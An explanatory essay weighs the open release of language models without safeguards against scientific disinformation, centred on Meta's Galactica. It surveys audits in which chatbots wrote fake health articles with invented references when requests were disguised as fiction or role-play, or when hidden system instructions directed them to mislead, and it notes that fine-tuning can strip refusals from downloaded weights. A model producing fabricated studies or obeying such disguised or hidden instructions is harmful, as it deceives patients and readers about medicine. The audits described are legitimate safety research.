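# Is it defensible to release a language model openly without safeguards against scientific disinformation?

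## Open release and the Galactica case

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. In an open release, the developer publishes the model itself online, so anyone can download it and run or alter it on their own machines. Some models released this way will write a persuasive case against a vaccine as readily as a fair summary of the evidence for it. AI researchers and journalists disagree about whether a developer can defend releasing such a model without safeguards against scientific disinformation.

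In this debate, disinformation is false or misleading content that someone makes or spreads to deceive. Misinformation is a broader term for any false or misleading content, regardless of intent. A safeguard is any measure meant to make a model less likely to produce or spread harmful output, whether through training, filters, or terms of access.

In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a much-discussed language model for science, along with a website where visitors could try it. Meta took the website down within days but left the model available. Much of the commentary doesn't distinguish the website from the model.

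### What a developer hands over

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. These start out more or less random, so the model's first predictions are useless. The developer then trains it on real text. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After many billions of tokens, the model predicts well enough to write fluent prose when its output is fed back in as input. To run the trained model, a user needs the weights and some comparatively short code, but not the training text.

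This first round produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the opening lines of an encyclopedia article on the dangers of some vaccine, it will probably go on describing those dangers, as such an article would. It has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Developers usually add a further round, called fine-tuning, in which they train the model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Examples of questions with helpful answers turn a base model into an assistant, and examples of refusals make it decline some requests. But someone who has the weights can use the same tools to fine-tune a model on conspiracy theories.

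A closed model runs on computers its developer controls. Users send it text and get answers back without receiving the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code.

There are many options between fully closed and fully open release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer has to decide which assets to release (weights, data, code), to whom, for what uses, and whether access will widen or narrow over time. At the closed end, people can use the model only through a web page. A developer can also let customers fine-tune the model without receiving its weights, as OpenAI allowed for GPT-3.5 by January 2024, or share the weights only with approved applicants. Meta took the latter approach in February 2023 with its next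 model, LLaMA, which researchers had to apply for using a form. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), somebody posted a download link on 4chan a week later. At the open end, anyone can download the weights, and a few projects also publish their training data.

Kapoor and colleagues draw the line at the weights, because many of the risks that people ascribe to open models arise once the developer gives up exclusive control over how others use the model. They list five properties that set open models apart:

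- Access is broader. Limits on who may download a file are hard to enforce, although running a large model still takes expertise and costly hardware.
- Users can customise the model much further. They can fine-tune it, compress it or cut parts of it away, and they can also train out whatever refusals the developer trained in. (Closed models that customers may fine-tune have a similar weakness.)
- Users can run and adapt the model locally, so that a hospital, say, need not send patient records to an outside company.
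- The developer cannot recall the model. It can ask the hosting site to stop further downloads, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on.
- The developer cannot monitor or moderate what people do with the model, since by default it sees none of the use. Where users rent the model from a specialised hosting company, the developer may be able to arrange some oversight with that company; on a private machine there is none.

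These same properties make openness both beneficial and dangerous. The last two probably matter most for disinformation. If a developer discovers that someone is using its closed model to produce fake vaccine studies, it can, at least in principle, cut that customer off. The developer of an open-weight model would normally not find out, and could do little if it did.

### What Meta published on 15 November 2022

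Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, argue that scientists have more literature than they can read and that search engines point to papers without organising their contents. They hoped that a language model could store scientific knowledge, combine it and reason about it. They trained theirs on 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million papers and most of the rest from code, reference works and databases, and ran through the collection about four and a quarter times. They chose the material for quality, whereas other developers took whatever they could gather from the web. Galactica was a base model, except that its training text included some 358 million tokens of worked tasks, such as questions with answers and articles with summaries, to make it usable straight away. They left full instruction training for others to do later.

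Galactica came in five sizes, with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion, 30 billion and 120 billion weights. To keep the largest accessible, Taylor and colleagues capped its size so that it would run on a single server of NVIDIA A100 chips. Meta AI made all five available for download. In the model card, the short document that accompanies the files, Meta AI's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* lists researchers as the main intended users and sets a Creative Commons licence that permits non-commercial use. It also cautions against "production use without safeguards" because language models hallucinate, meaning that they produce fluent statements with no basis in fact. So Meta knew that the model needed safeguards for some purposes, and left them to whoever built something on it. Neither the licence nor the caution addresses a person who wants the false statements, and a propagandist with nothing to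 sell could comply with a ban on commercial use.

The demo was a separate website where visitors typed a request and got back a literature review, an encyclopedia article, lecture notes or an answer. Meta hosted it, as with any closed service, and could change it or switch it off.

Visitors would have had some trouble judging how far to trust Galactica from Meta's claims and warnings about it. The launch message, which Greene (2022) reproduces, said that Galactica could summarise literature, solve mathematical problems, "generate Wiki articles" and write scientific code, and invited readers to explore the model and get the weights. The website, quoted in Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022), offered "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote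 on Twitter that users could type in a text and Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". The website also warned visitors in capital letters never to follow a language model's advice without verification, and according to AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science*, every output carried a fine-print warning that it might be unreliable.

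### What the paper measured

Before the launch, Taylor and colleagues tested Galactica and other models for truthfulness on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects. The largest Galactica model chose the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT, a general-purpose Meta model with 175 billion weights, and 19% for BLOOM, an open model of about the same size. Taylor and colleagues report this as an advance on other models and add that "absolute performance is still low". Because they had selected their training text so carefully, they also infer that bad data cannot be the only reason language models do poorly on this test, which counts against their own approach.

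The citation results also matter for a model that writes in the style of a journal article. The largest model supplied the right reference for 36.6% of passages from which one had been removed. It did better at naming the paper that introduced a given concept (51.9% for machine learning, 69.1% for other fields). These scores beat the search tools that Taylor and colleagues used for comparison, the best of which got 8.2% on the passages. This is an improvement for a scientist who will look the reference up, but a reader who takes a list of references as a sign that somebody has checked the claims is in a worse position.

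None of these tests bears directly on disinformation. TruthfulQA measures whether a model picks the true answer when nobody is steering it towards a false one, as a propagandist would. The paper's section on toxicity and bias covers stereotypes, offensive language and TruthfulQA, and Galactica does better than the comparison models on most measures. The limitations listed in the next section include gaps in the training text, a bias towards much-cited papers and the lack of any notion of geometry, and the plans for future work include a way to verify outputs. Taylor and colleagues do not assess deliberate misuse in either section. They did not ask how well the model would write a false paper for someone who wanted one, or how such a paper would compare with what that person could already produce.

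### Two days online

Visitors to the demo soon provided anecdotal evidence that Galactica could produce falsehoods without being asked for them. When one visitor asked whether vaccines cause autism, Galactica answered no, then yes, then no again in a single reply, according to CNET's *Meta trained AI on 48M science papers* (2022). CNET's reporter asked for lecture notes on bone biology and got notes that would have earned a student a failing grade. The reporter also found that many of the references in the model's output appeared to be fabricated. The blog AI Weirdness asked a leading question, which vaccine had undergone insufficient clinical trials, and Galactica named Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine.

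Tristan Greene, a journalist at The Next Web, tried to get Galactica to produce falsehoods, and obtained research papers and encyclopedia entries on the benefits of suicide, antisemitism and eating crushed glass. According to the output, eating glass helped with weight loss by supplying "dietary silicon". Greene observes that dietary silicon is a real research subject, so someone could attach the invented claim to genuine papers and make it look respectable. This example is more relevant to disinformation than the vaccine answer, which contradicted itself within three sentences and could hardly have persuaded anyone.

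Greene also writes that everything the model produced was demonstrably wrong, which is too strong. A commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism* pasted in an unedited Galactica article on word embeddings (a standard way to represent words as lists of numbers), and it is a serviceable introduction. Most of these examples come from people posting whatever struck them, so they don't show how often the model went wrong.

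The demo had a safeguard, a filter that blocked certain topics. Vice reported that the computer science researcher Willie Agnew got no results for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS". Omar Sanseviero of Hugging Face, whose site hosts the weights, posting as osanseviero (2022), thought the filter well-intentioned but objected that it censored content about minorities and that Meta had not explained how it worked. It was also poorly suited to preventing disinformation. Blocking the word "AIDS" would stop a student looking for an accurate account of the disease, yet the filter allowed a request for a paper praising crushed glass. The filter was part of the website, so anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model without it.

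Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November, two days after the launch. It said it had "paused the demo for now" and that the models remained available to researchers who wanted to study the work or reproduce the results. The next day, Sanseviero switched off the box on the model's Hugging Face page that let visitors try it, according to the page's edit history at Hugging Face (2022). The files stayed available, and a later copy of the page still shows instructions for loading the largest model and 701 downloads in the preceding month.

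Gelman remarked that he did not quite understand what pausing the demo meant if the models remained available. The pause cut off casual visitors, but anyone able to run the files still had access, which would have included a disinformation campaign with a technician on its staff.

### Critics and defenders

Critics objected to Galactica for different reasons. Michael Black, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, tested it on subjects he knew and found the output wrong or biased every time, though it "sounded right and authoritative". He worried that plausible text would slip into real submissions, that reviewers would have difficulty spotting it, and that later papers would copy its false citations. He spoke of an era of "deep scientific fakes". His argument does not depend on anyone intending to deceive, because busy or careless researchers could cause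 the same harm. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), he did not think a warning label would help.

Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington who studies how information spreads, traced the problem to how Meta had presented Galactica. He called the model a "random bullshit generator", with no motive to deceive and no regard for truth, and objected that Meta had offered a fancy form of autocomplete as a place to get facts. Better advertising would answer much of this objection, but it would not address the prediction of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of such models, that Galactica could be the "tipping point in a gigantic increase in the flow of misinformation". Marcus had asked Galactica for an article about himself and judged 85% of it false, though it read plausibly.

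Greene made the argument most relevant to disinformation. He said that people with political and financial motives want tools for mass-producing falsehoods and will not disclose where the text came from, and that journalists cannot write corrections as fast as a machine can write errors. He concluded that developers who are not thinking about how to keep such people from using a model should perhaps not deploy it. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar argument to CNET, although he was thinking more of chemical weapons than false papers, and of models more advanced than Galactica. He asked Meta to add filters and said that researchers should probe a model for such hazards before releasing it.

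LeCun answered several of these critics. In a comment under Gelman's post, he wrote that Galactica was a research project, not a product, and described it as a "super predictive keyboard" to help scientists write their own papers. Gelman replied that the earlier promise of a complete paper had given him a different impression. LeCun held that some critics had greatly overestimated the risk and not considered the benefits fairly, and that most of them had never used the model. He compared the complaint about crushed glass to a demand to ban kitchen knives because people can stab with them. When Greene raised the dangerous outputs on Twitter, LeCun recommended the paper's section on toxicity and bias. That section does not cover the case Greene was describing, in which someone deliberately prompts the model for false science.

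Gelman thought the software was impressive and was sorry to see the demo go, but he did not accept that prompts about antisemitism or glass were an abuse of it. He said that if the purpose of a public demo is to find weaknesses, these are weaknesses, and that other people might well want to produce such articles in bulk. He said he did not know whether the good would outweigh the bad.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent teacher of machine learning, is sometimes counted among the defenders. His letter *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* supports the researchers and deplores the abuse they received, but is less favorable about the release. Ng saw exciting uses but also a "risk of large-scale fakery", and would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo went up, perhaps with limited-access trials. He also thought it reasonable to hold a company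 with Meta's resources and record to a higher standard than a small one. He congratulated the researchers on withdrawing "the model", although they had withdrawn only the demo. The letter does not address whether the weights should have stayed public.

Sanseviero defended openness in itself, because public weights let outsiders evaluate a model more transparently than a paid service does. He criticised nearly everything else about the release: the hype, the thin documentation, a "somewhat hidden" model card, and a demo whose pages looked too much like real papers.

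### What Meta's researchers said a year later

By November 2023, some of those responsible for Galactica had changed their minds about parts of the release. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2023), Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, explained that the eight people who built the model were overstretched and had "lost situational awareness" in releasing a demo of a base model without checks. He said they had wanted to learn what scientific questions people would ask, so that they could use them in later fine-tuning. They had also assumed in good faith that they could share the model "warts and all", with four disclaimers, so that people could see what it could do. He added that they "should have known better".

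Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, said in a VentureBeat interview that month that Galactica was "absolutely a research project". Meta had meant the release to be low-key, she said, but people expected a product, and the gap between that expectation and the state of the research was too big. She said Meta had "probably misjudged" this. It had also published no guide to responsible use, which she said it had since learned to do. "If I was to do it today," she said, "we would just manage the release."

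Pineau regretted how Meta had handled expectations, and Taylor regretted the demo. Pineau did not say that Meta should have withheld the weights, and she mentioned with some pride that people were still asking her for the model. LLaMA's application form suggests that Meta had second thoughts about releasing weights openly, but LeCun attributed it to the abuse over Galactica, not to any harm the model had done.

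### Two decisions

In November 2022 Meta made two decisions that need separate defences. It published Galactica's weights, and it did so without safeguards against misuse. The usual arguments for openness, such as Sanseviero's about independent evaluation, support the first decision, but the second does not follow from it. Meta could have fine-tuned the model to refuse requests for fraudulent papers before publishing the weights, or tested for deliberate misuse beforehand and reported the results, and the release would have been just as open. It could also have kept the weights private and run a demo without safeguards. The closest Meta's people came to giving a reason for the second decision was Taylor's wish to show the model with its faults, which he offered as an explanation of something that had not worked.

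Anyone defending the developer therefore has to show that it is acceptable to release such a model irreversibly, and also that it is acceptable to do so without safeguards against people who want to use it to produce scientific disinformation.

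## Disinformation, honest error and who decides what is false

Whether a false statement counts as disinformation depends on why someone made or shared it. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) reserve "misinformation" for falsehoods that people spread inadvertently. The broader sense of the word, which ignores intent, is often more practical because someone who comes across a false claim online seldom knows whether its author believed it.

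When a language model writes disinformation, the intention behind it comes from someone else. Modi and colleagues attribute that intention to the malicious person exploiting the model. That person is usually the one typing, but not always. Someone could set up a chatbot on a health website with hidden instructions to discourage vaccination, and visitors who asked honest questions would then receive disinformation.

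A model's own error is a false statement that nobody wanted, such as Galactica's inconsistent answer on whether vaccines cause autism. Such errors have been common. HealthDay (2026) reports that in February 2025 Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five popular chatbots health questions from areas prone to misinformation, and that two experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic. Developers have since replaced those models, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones.

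### An invented study

Shortly after the Galactica episode, an independent researcher, Shawn Oakley, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to write about vaccines "in the style of disinformation". ChatGPT wrote that a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* had found the Covid-19 vaccine effective in only about 2 out of 100 people. Both the study and the statistic were made up. Gary Marcus, one of Galactica's critics, recounts this in Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, and adds that Oakley easily obtained fake studies on other subjects, from medicine to politics to religion.

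The sentence about the vaccine attributes a study to a journal that never published it and reports a finding that nobody made. Anyone with access to the journal's archive can confirm both errors. The sentence also misstates how well the vaccine works, but a reader needs to know something about the vaccine trials to notice that.

Oakley had asked ChatGPT for a falsehood, so it had not malfunctioned in any simple sense. He wanted to show what the system would write, not to deceive anyone. If an anti-vaccine campaigner had requested the same passage and posted it, it would have been disinformation. If ChatGPT had given it to a parent who asked how well the vaccine works, it would have been the model's error, and if the parent had believed it and forwarded it to relatives, they would have been spreading misinformation in good faith. The wording is the same in every case, so a filter that examines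 only the output cannot distinguish between them. The request provides slightly more evidence, but a campaigner can leave out the word "disinformation".

Some people mislead without caring whether anyone believes the particular claim. Marcus cites a 2016 Rand report on Russia's "Firehose of Falsehood", propaganda that relies on volume and aims to leave people unsure what to trust. Contradictory output suits that aim well enough, so Marcus thinks unreliable models help such propagandists. He also mentions scammers who could fill websites with questionable medical advice to sell advertising. It seems reasonable to call both disinformation, since both lead readers to think that somebody has grounds for what is on the page. But I doubt that any definition will cleanly separate the scammer from the merely careless blogger.

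### Hard cases

Suppose a parent who sincerely believes that vaccines cause autism asks a model for help arguing the point. Polling by the health policy organisation KFF suggests that firm believers are a minority. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) reports that 63% of adults had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine has been proven to cause autism, but most people were uncertain about it. The parent is not producing disinformation, because they think the claim is true. A model could help them honestly by setting out the studies that believers cite and how reviewers have assessed them. If it adds an invented study, the parent will pass on a fabrication in good faith. Their sincerity matters to whether we should blame them, but their readers will be as badly misled as they would be by a propagandist.

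A researcher who needs false claims to train a detector is in the opposite position, because the text is false on purpose and deceives nobody. The misinformation researchers van der Linden and Kyrychenko, quoted in HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, propose a similar use of false claims in training language models. A developer would instruct a model to produce misinformation while fine-tuning it on false health claims. The model should then be more likely to push back on such claims when it is later told to be helpful. A safeguard strict enough to stop Oakley's request could easily block this work as well. But a propagandist who got hold of the researcher's data could also use it.

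Modi and colleagues tested chatbots on six false health claims, including that sunscreen causes cancer and that vaccines cause autism. A third of their prompts framed the claim as fiction. They counted an output as disinformation if it presented the claim as fact without a correction, refutation or disclaimer. This makes sense in an audit, where the researchers had written the fiction as a disguise, and they point out that real health disinformation often takes the form of stories. But if a novelist asked for a charismatic quack's speech against vaccination, the same rule would probably class it as disinformation unless it came with a correction or disclaimer.

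The falsehood can also come from a document that the user supplies. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, an article for the German technology site heise, describes a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Doctors inserted a false recommendation into real hospital discharge letters, for example that the patient should drink a glass of cold milk daily to soothe the oesophagus. The researchers also used false claims from Reddit and invented case histories, and put more than 3.4 million queries to 20 models. According to Dennstädt, the models accepted the false material as true in 46.1% of cases when it came in a clinical letter, compared with about 8.9% for the Reddit posts. They accepted it more often when the query added that a senior clinician had confirmed the statement. GPT-4o did best, accepting 10.6% overall, while several models accepted more than 60%.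 (These models are now some generations old.)

If a doctor asks a model to check such a letter and it fails to catch the mistaken advice about milk, the model has made an error. If the doctor asks only for a summary, it's less clear that including the advice is wrong, since an accurate summary of a mistaken letter contains the mistake. And if somebody had planted the advice to harm patients, the summary would pass disinformation on to the next reader, even though neither the model nor the doctor intended to deceive anyone.

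### The objection about an arbiter

A safeguard can rarely establish what the user intends, so it has to rely largely on content. This leads to an objection to having such safeguards at all. To block scientific falsehoods, a developer needs a standard for telling them from truths. The developer must set this standard or borrow it from a government agency or scientific bodies, and any of these can be wrong, give in to political pressure or change position. Building the standard into a model lets whoever set it decide what a great many people may argue with the model's help. On this view, it is better to release the model without the safeguard and let readers judge.

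Events in the United States since 2025 have given this objection a good deal of support. For years the federal public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), held that there was no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November 2025 it rewrote its webpage on the subject (Kekatos, 2025, *CDC webpage says link between autism and vaccines has been ignored*). *Autism and Vaccines* now states that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim". The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., personally ordered the change, according to Fortune (2025).

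Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, responded that the government had changed the site "to promote false information", according to Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025). Sean O'Leary, head of the academy's infectious diseases committee, said that "we can no longer trust health-related information coming from our government". The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk. CBS News reported at the time that, according to a note, the heading remained because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, a senator and physician who had backed Kennedy's confirmation. By September 2026 the note no longer mentioned the agreement.

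The CDC acknowledges that reviews by the Institute of Medicine and a federal research agency found strong evidence of no association between MMR and autism, but objects that the studies were observational and had methodological flaws. For the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, it quotes the Institute's 2012 conclusion that the evidence was "inadequate to accept or reject a causal relationship". It then argues that no study supports the claim that any of the seven vaccines recommended in a child's first year do not cause autism. Alison Singer, president of the Autism Science Foundation, replied that no study can show that one thing does not cause another, and that a very large number of studies clear vaccines of causing autism.

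I think Singer has the stronger argument. By the CDC's new standard, hardly any reassurance about any medicine would be evidence-based. But the episode is still awkward for a developer who wants to use official sources to decide what is false. A model trained in October 2025 to refuse requests that contradicted the CDC would have been refusing to argue for the CDC's new position by the end of November. The developer of a closed model could correct this, but copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded would still follow the old position.

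America.gov, a federal chatbot launched on 29 September 2026, raises the same problem. It promises "simple answers only from official government sources", and its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, according to *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* by Céline Gounder, a physician and CBS News correspondent. She asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects to see what it got right and wrong. Judging that requires a standard other than the official sources themselves. The chatbot initially contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including about the 2020 election, but almost immediately stopped addressing certain political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that some users got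 answers and others refusals.

The federal government has also moved to drop misinformation from its guidance on AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST (2026) still listed this among its tasks in a March presentation, and in August it said on its website that a revised version was in progress. The framework is voluntary, so the change would not stop a developer from guarding against disinformation, though it would remove one official reason for doing so. The government continues to judge some of what models produce, as the same presentation lists work on detecting deepfakes and on testing Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points.

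### How far the objection goes

All this counts against using a government agency as the arbiter. It counts less against using the broader scientific consensus, which did not change when the CDC's webpage did. Modi and colleagues judged 540 outputs by established consensus, and their two reviewers agreed on every one. But they had chosen claims on which the consensus is firm, so this does not show that the method would work on claims scientists still dispute.

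A model released without safeguards would still not be neutral. At a summit on the day America.gov launched, Kennedy said that AI would let Americans "fact check their own medical advice". In *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (Perrone, 2026), the bioethicist Zeke Emanuel replies that AI aggregates the medical literature, so people get medical expertise from it. Kennedy's spokesperson called this "one narrow use" of the technology. If Emanuel is broadly right, a developer already favours some sources over others when it chooses the training text, as Meta did when it built Galactica mostly from scientific papers. Still, the objection has more force against a model that refuses to help anybody argue against the consensus than against one that gives the consensus view when asked a plain question.

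### Fabrication as a narrower target

A developer can avoid much of the problem by aiming safeguards at fabrication instead of at false conclusions. Fabrication here means invented studies and figures, and words or findings attributed to people or journals that never published them. Identifying it does not require settling any scientific dispute. Oakley's example is fabrication because the journal never published the study, which readers can confirm just as easily whether or not they think the vaccine works. The CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics draw different conclusions about vaccines and autism, but either can check the CDC's quotation from the Institute of Medicine's 2012 report against the cited page.

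Fabrications may also account for much of the persuasion. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* (Malkoç, 2026) describes "clinical language shielding", in which medical terminology and fabricated citations make a false claim look credible. It also describes two other techniques that depend on a false source: deepfake videos that use a real doctor's face and voice, and clusters of fake websites and patient testimonials that seem to confirm one another. The framework is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole. The results from the discharge letters partly fit it, but they concern what models accept rather than how people behave.

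This kind of safeguard also doesn't depend on the user's intention. Refusing to present an invented study as real would protect the sincere parent as well as hinder the propagandist. The safeguard is easiest to apply when the user openly asks for a fake study, because the request alone is enough to justify refusing. Checking whether a citation in the output is genuine is harder and usually requires a database search. Galactica could not have checked citations reliably from its weights, given its citation results in Meta's own test.

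Several hard cases remain. The novelist and the researcher may both legitimately need fabricated studies, and a propagandist can claim to be either. A developer could require a label on the text, but the user can delete it. The advice to drink cold milk contains no false citation, so only someone with medical knowledge would recognise it as a mistake. A bare assertion that sunscreen causes cancer contains no false citation either, so a developer has to rely on scientific consensus to judge it. A study with invented data published in a real journal would pass as genuine, at least until the journal retracted it.

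The most serious gap is misleading use of genuine evidence. The CDC's page cites a large Danish study that reported no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders from vaccines containing aluminium. It then picks out one result from the supplementary material, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per extra milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. Readers can look up the result because the agency names the figure it appears in, but to judge whether it means anything, they have to consider how many comparisons the researchers made and how the others came out. A campaigner could use a model to build a case against a vaccine entirely from results selected like this one, without inventing any studies.

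## Safeguards and what survives of them in a downloaded model

To keep a language model from inventing vaccine studies, a developer can change its weights, add other software around them, or limit who gets them and on what terms. Changes to the weights are included in the download, so they still have an effect until the user alters the weights. The other measures mostly depend on the developer running the model.

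### Safeguards outside the weights

A filter is a separate program that checks each request before it reaches the model, or each answer before it reaches the user. It could block a request for a fake vaccine trial. With access to a database of journal articles, it could also catch references to studies that don't exist. On a downloaded copy, the filter runs only if the owner wants it to, as with Galactica's topic filter. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that releasing such tools alongside the weights can be very valuable, but that the tools are trivial to disable.

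Marking generated text may help readers and platforms recognise it later, but doesn't stop anyone from producing it. The simplest mark is a disclaimer. Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024), in *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, found that ChatGPT added a disclaimer to 37 of the 40 false articles about cancer they asked it to write. The disclaimer came after the references, where anyone could easily spot and delete it.

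A watermark is a secret pattern in a text's wording that a detector can look for afterwards. The software that picks each word creates it by slightly favouring some words over others. Whoever runs a downloaded model also runs this software, and can replace it with an ordinary version. Developers can try to build a mark into the weights instead, but according to Casper and colleagues they still struggle to make such marks both inconspicuous and hard to remove. Even a mark that survived would show only where the text came from. An accurate vaccine leaflet written by the model would carry it too, and Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* that content isn't misinformation just because AI produced it.

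A licence could forbid using the model to deceive people about medicine. Its terms still apply after the download, but the developer can't see whether users follow them. Researchers are developing ways to tell from a model's weights which earlier model it was derived from, and Casper and colleagues suggest that this could help enforce licences. These methods would be of little use against a campaign that publishes text but not its model's weights.

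Restricting who may download a model works until somebody passes the files on, as happened with LLaMA. An application form might keep out an anti-vaccine group that applied under its own name, but not one that lied. A developer can also keep part of the model on its own server, so that nobody else can run the whole model independently. Casper and colleagues discuss such split models as a possible step towards open release. They are slower because the two parts must keep exchanging data, and they are not open-weight models in the usual sense.

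### Refusals

A model fine-tuned on examples of refusals also tends to refuse similar requests that were not in its training data. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, a model that refuses to write up a fake vaccine trial on the developer's website will, by default, also refuse when someone downloads it and runs it on their own laptop.

The change is shallow, though. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact underneath, so a little more training can bring them back. Some developers have designed refusals and related measures to resist such retraining, but Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have repeatedly undone those too, with modest effort. People have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and some share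 models they have adapted for harmful purposes.

Some models rarely refused to write misinformation even before anyone removed their safeguards. *Limited Effectiveness of LLM-based Data Augmentation for COVID-19 Misinformation Stance Detection* (2025) reports how often four models refused to write Covid-19 misinformation for use as extra training material for a classifier. Of the two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B refused 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B refused 12.6%. The closed models were not clearly stricter, since GPT-4o refused 3.8% of the time and GPT-3.5 refused 18.7%. *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (Zugecova, Macko and colleagues, 2024) tested open and closed models by requesting false news articles tailored to particular readers, and found that safety filters and disclaimers did not work properly in most of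 them.

### What the audits found

Overlapping groups of researchers, mostly in Australia, have run three audits of how readily chatbots produce health disinformation. In September 2023, Menz and colleagues sent five chatbots 40 requests each for blog posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. Each post had to include an attention-grabbing title, testimonials from a doctor and a patient, and two realistic journal references, made up if necessary. ChatGPT, Google's Bard and HuggingChat, which ran Meta's open-weight Llama 2, wrote 113 of the 120 posts requested from them. Claude 2 and Microsoft's Copilot wrote none, even when the researchers presented the request as fiction or gave the chatbot a role to play.

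ChatGPT and Copilot both ran on GPT-4, so Copilot's refusals probably came from a filter that Microsoft had added. Twelve weeks later Copilot wrote the posts in response to undisguised requests, and the researchers could not tell whether Microsoft had intended the change. They had used Claude 2 through Poe, a website that offers many companies' models. To find out where its refusals came from, they also tried Claude on Anthropic's own website and Llama 2 on Poe. Claude still refused and Llama 2 complied, so they concluded that the safeguard was part of Claude itself. These results rule out a filter at Poe but don't quite rule out one at Anthropic, because Claude is a closed model and other websites reach it through Anthropic's service.

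On vaccines, by contrast, an open-weight model did better than a leading closed one, though the test was very small. In December 2023 the researchers asked each chatbot five times for a post claiming that vaccines cause autism. Copilot complied with the direct request and ChatGPT complied when they disguised it, but Llama 2, the open-weight model, refused both.

Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, tested a setup similar to a health website whose chatbot has hidden instructions to mislead. Through the interfaces that companies provide for software developers, they instructed five models to answer health questions wrongly in a formal, scientific tone, then asked each model ten questions twice. The questions, listed in The ASCO Post's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious,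 False Health Information*, included "Are vaccines safe?" Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation: all 20 from each of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok Beta and the open-weight Llama 3.2, and 8 of the 20 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Baydili and colleagues caution that the 88% applies to the model versions and instructions tested, and is not an error rate for normal use. But a propagandist running a downloaded model would write similar instructions, so the test is fairly realistic for that case.

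In a later audit, Modi and colleagues submitted 90 prompts to each of six consumer platforms over four days in November 2025. Some prompts requested fiction, and the rest were split equally between direct requests and requests that gave the chatbot a role. The table shows how many produced disinformation.

| Platform and model | Direct (of 30) | Role (of 30) | Fiction (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
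| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 |

Gemini refused every direct request but complied with 58 of the 60 disguised ones, so it would have scored as well as Claude in an audit that used only direct requests. Meta AI was the only platform running an open-weight model. It complied with 47% of direct requests, the same share as Copilot, and with more requests overall than any other platform. The versions tested are now a year old.

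In early 2025, Yang, Tian and colleagues asked seven models, including the open-weight Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, for statements supporting misleading medical claims, with two references each (*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, 2026). If a model declined, they tried up to three disguised requests. V3 complied in all 50 cases and R1 in 49. The most resistant model, a reasoning version of GPT-4o in Copilot, complied in 35. The researchers checked 600 references the models supplied and found that 336 did not exist.

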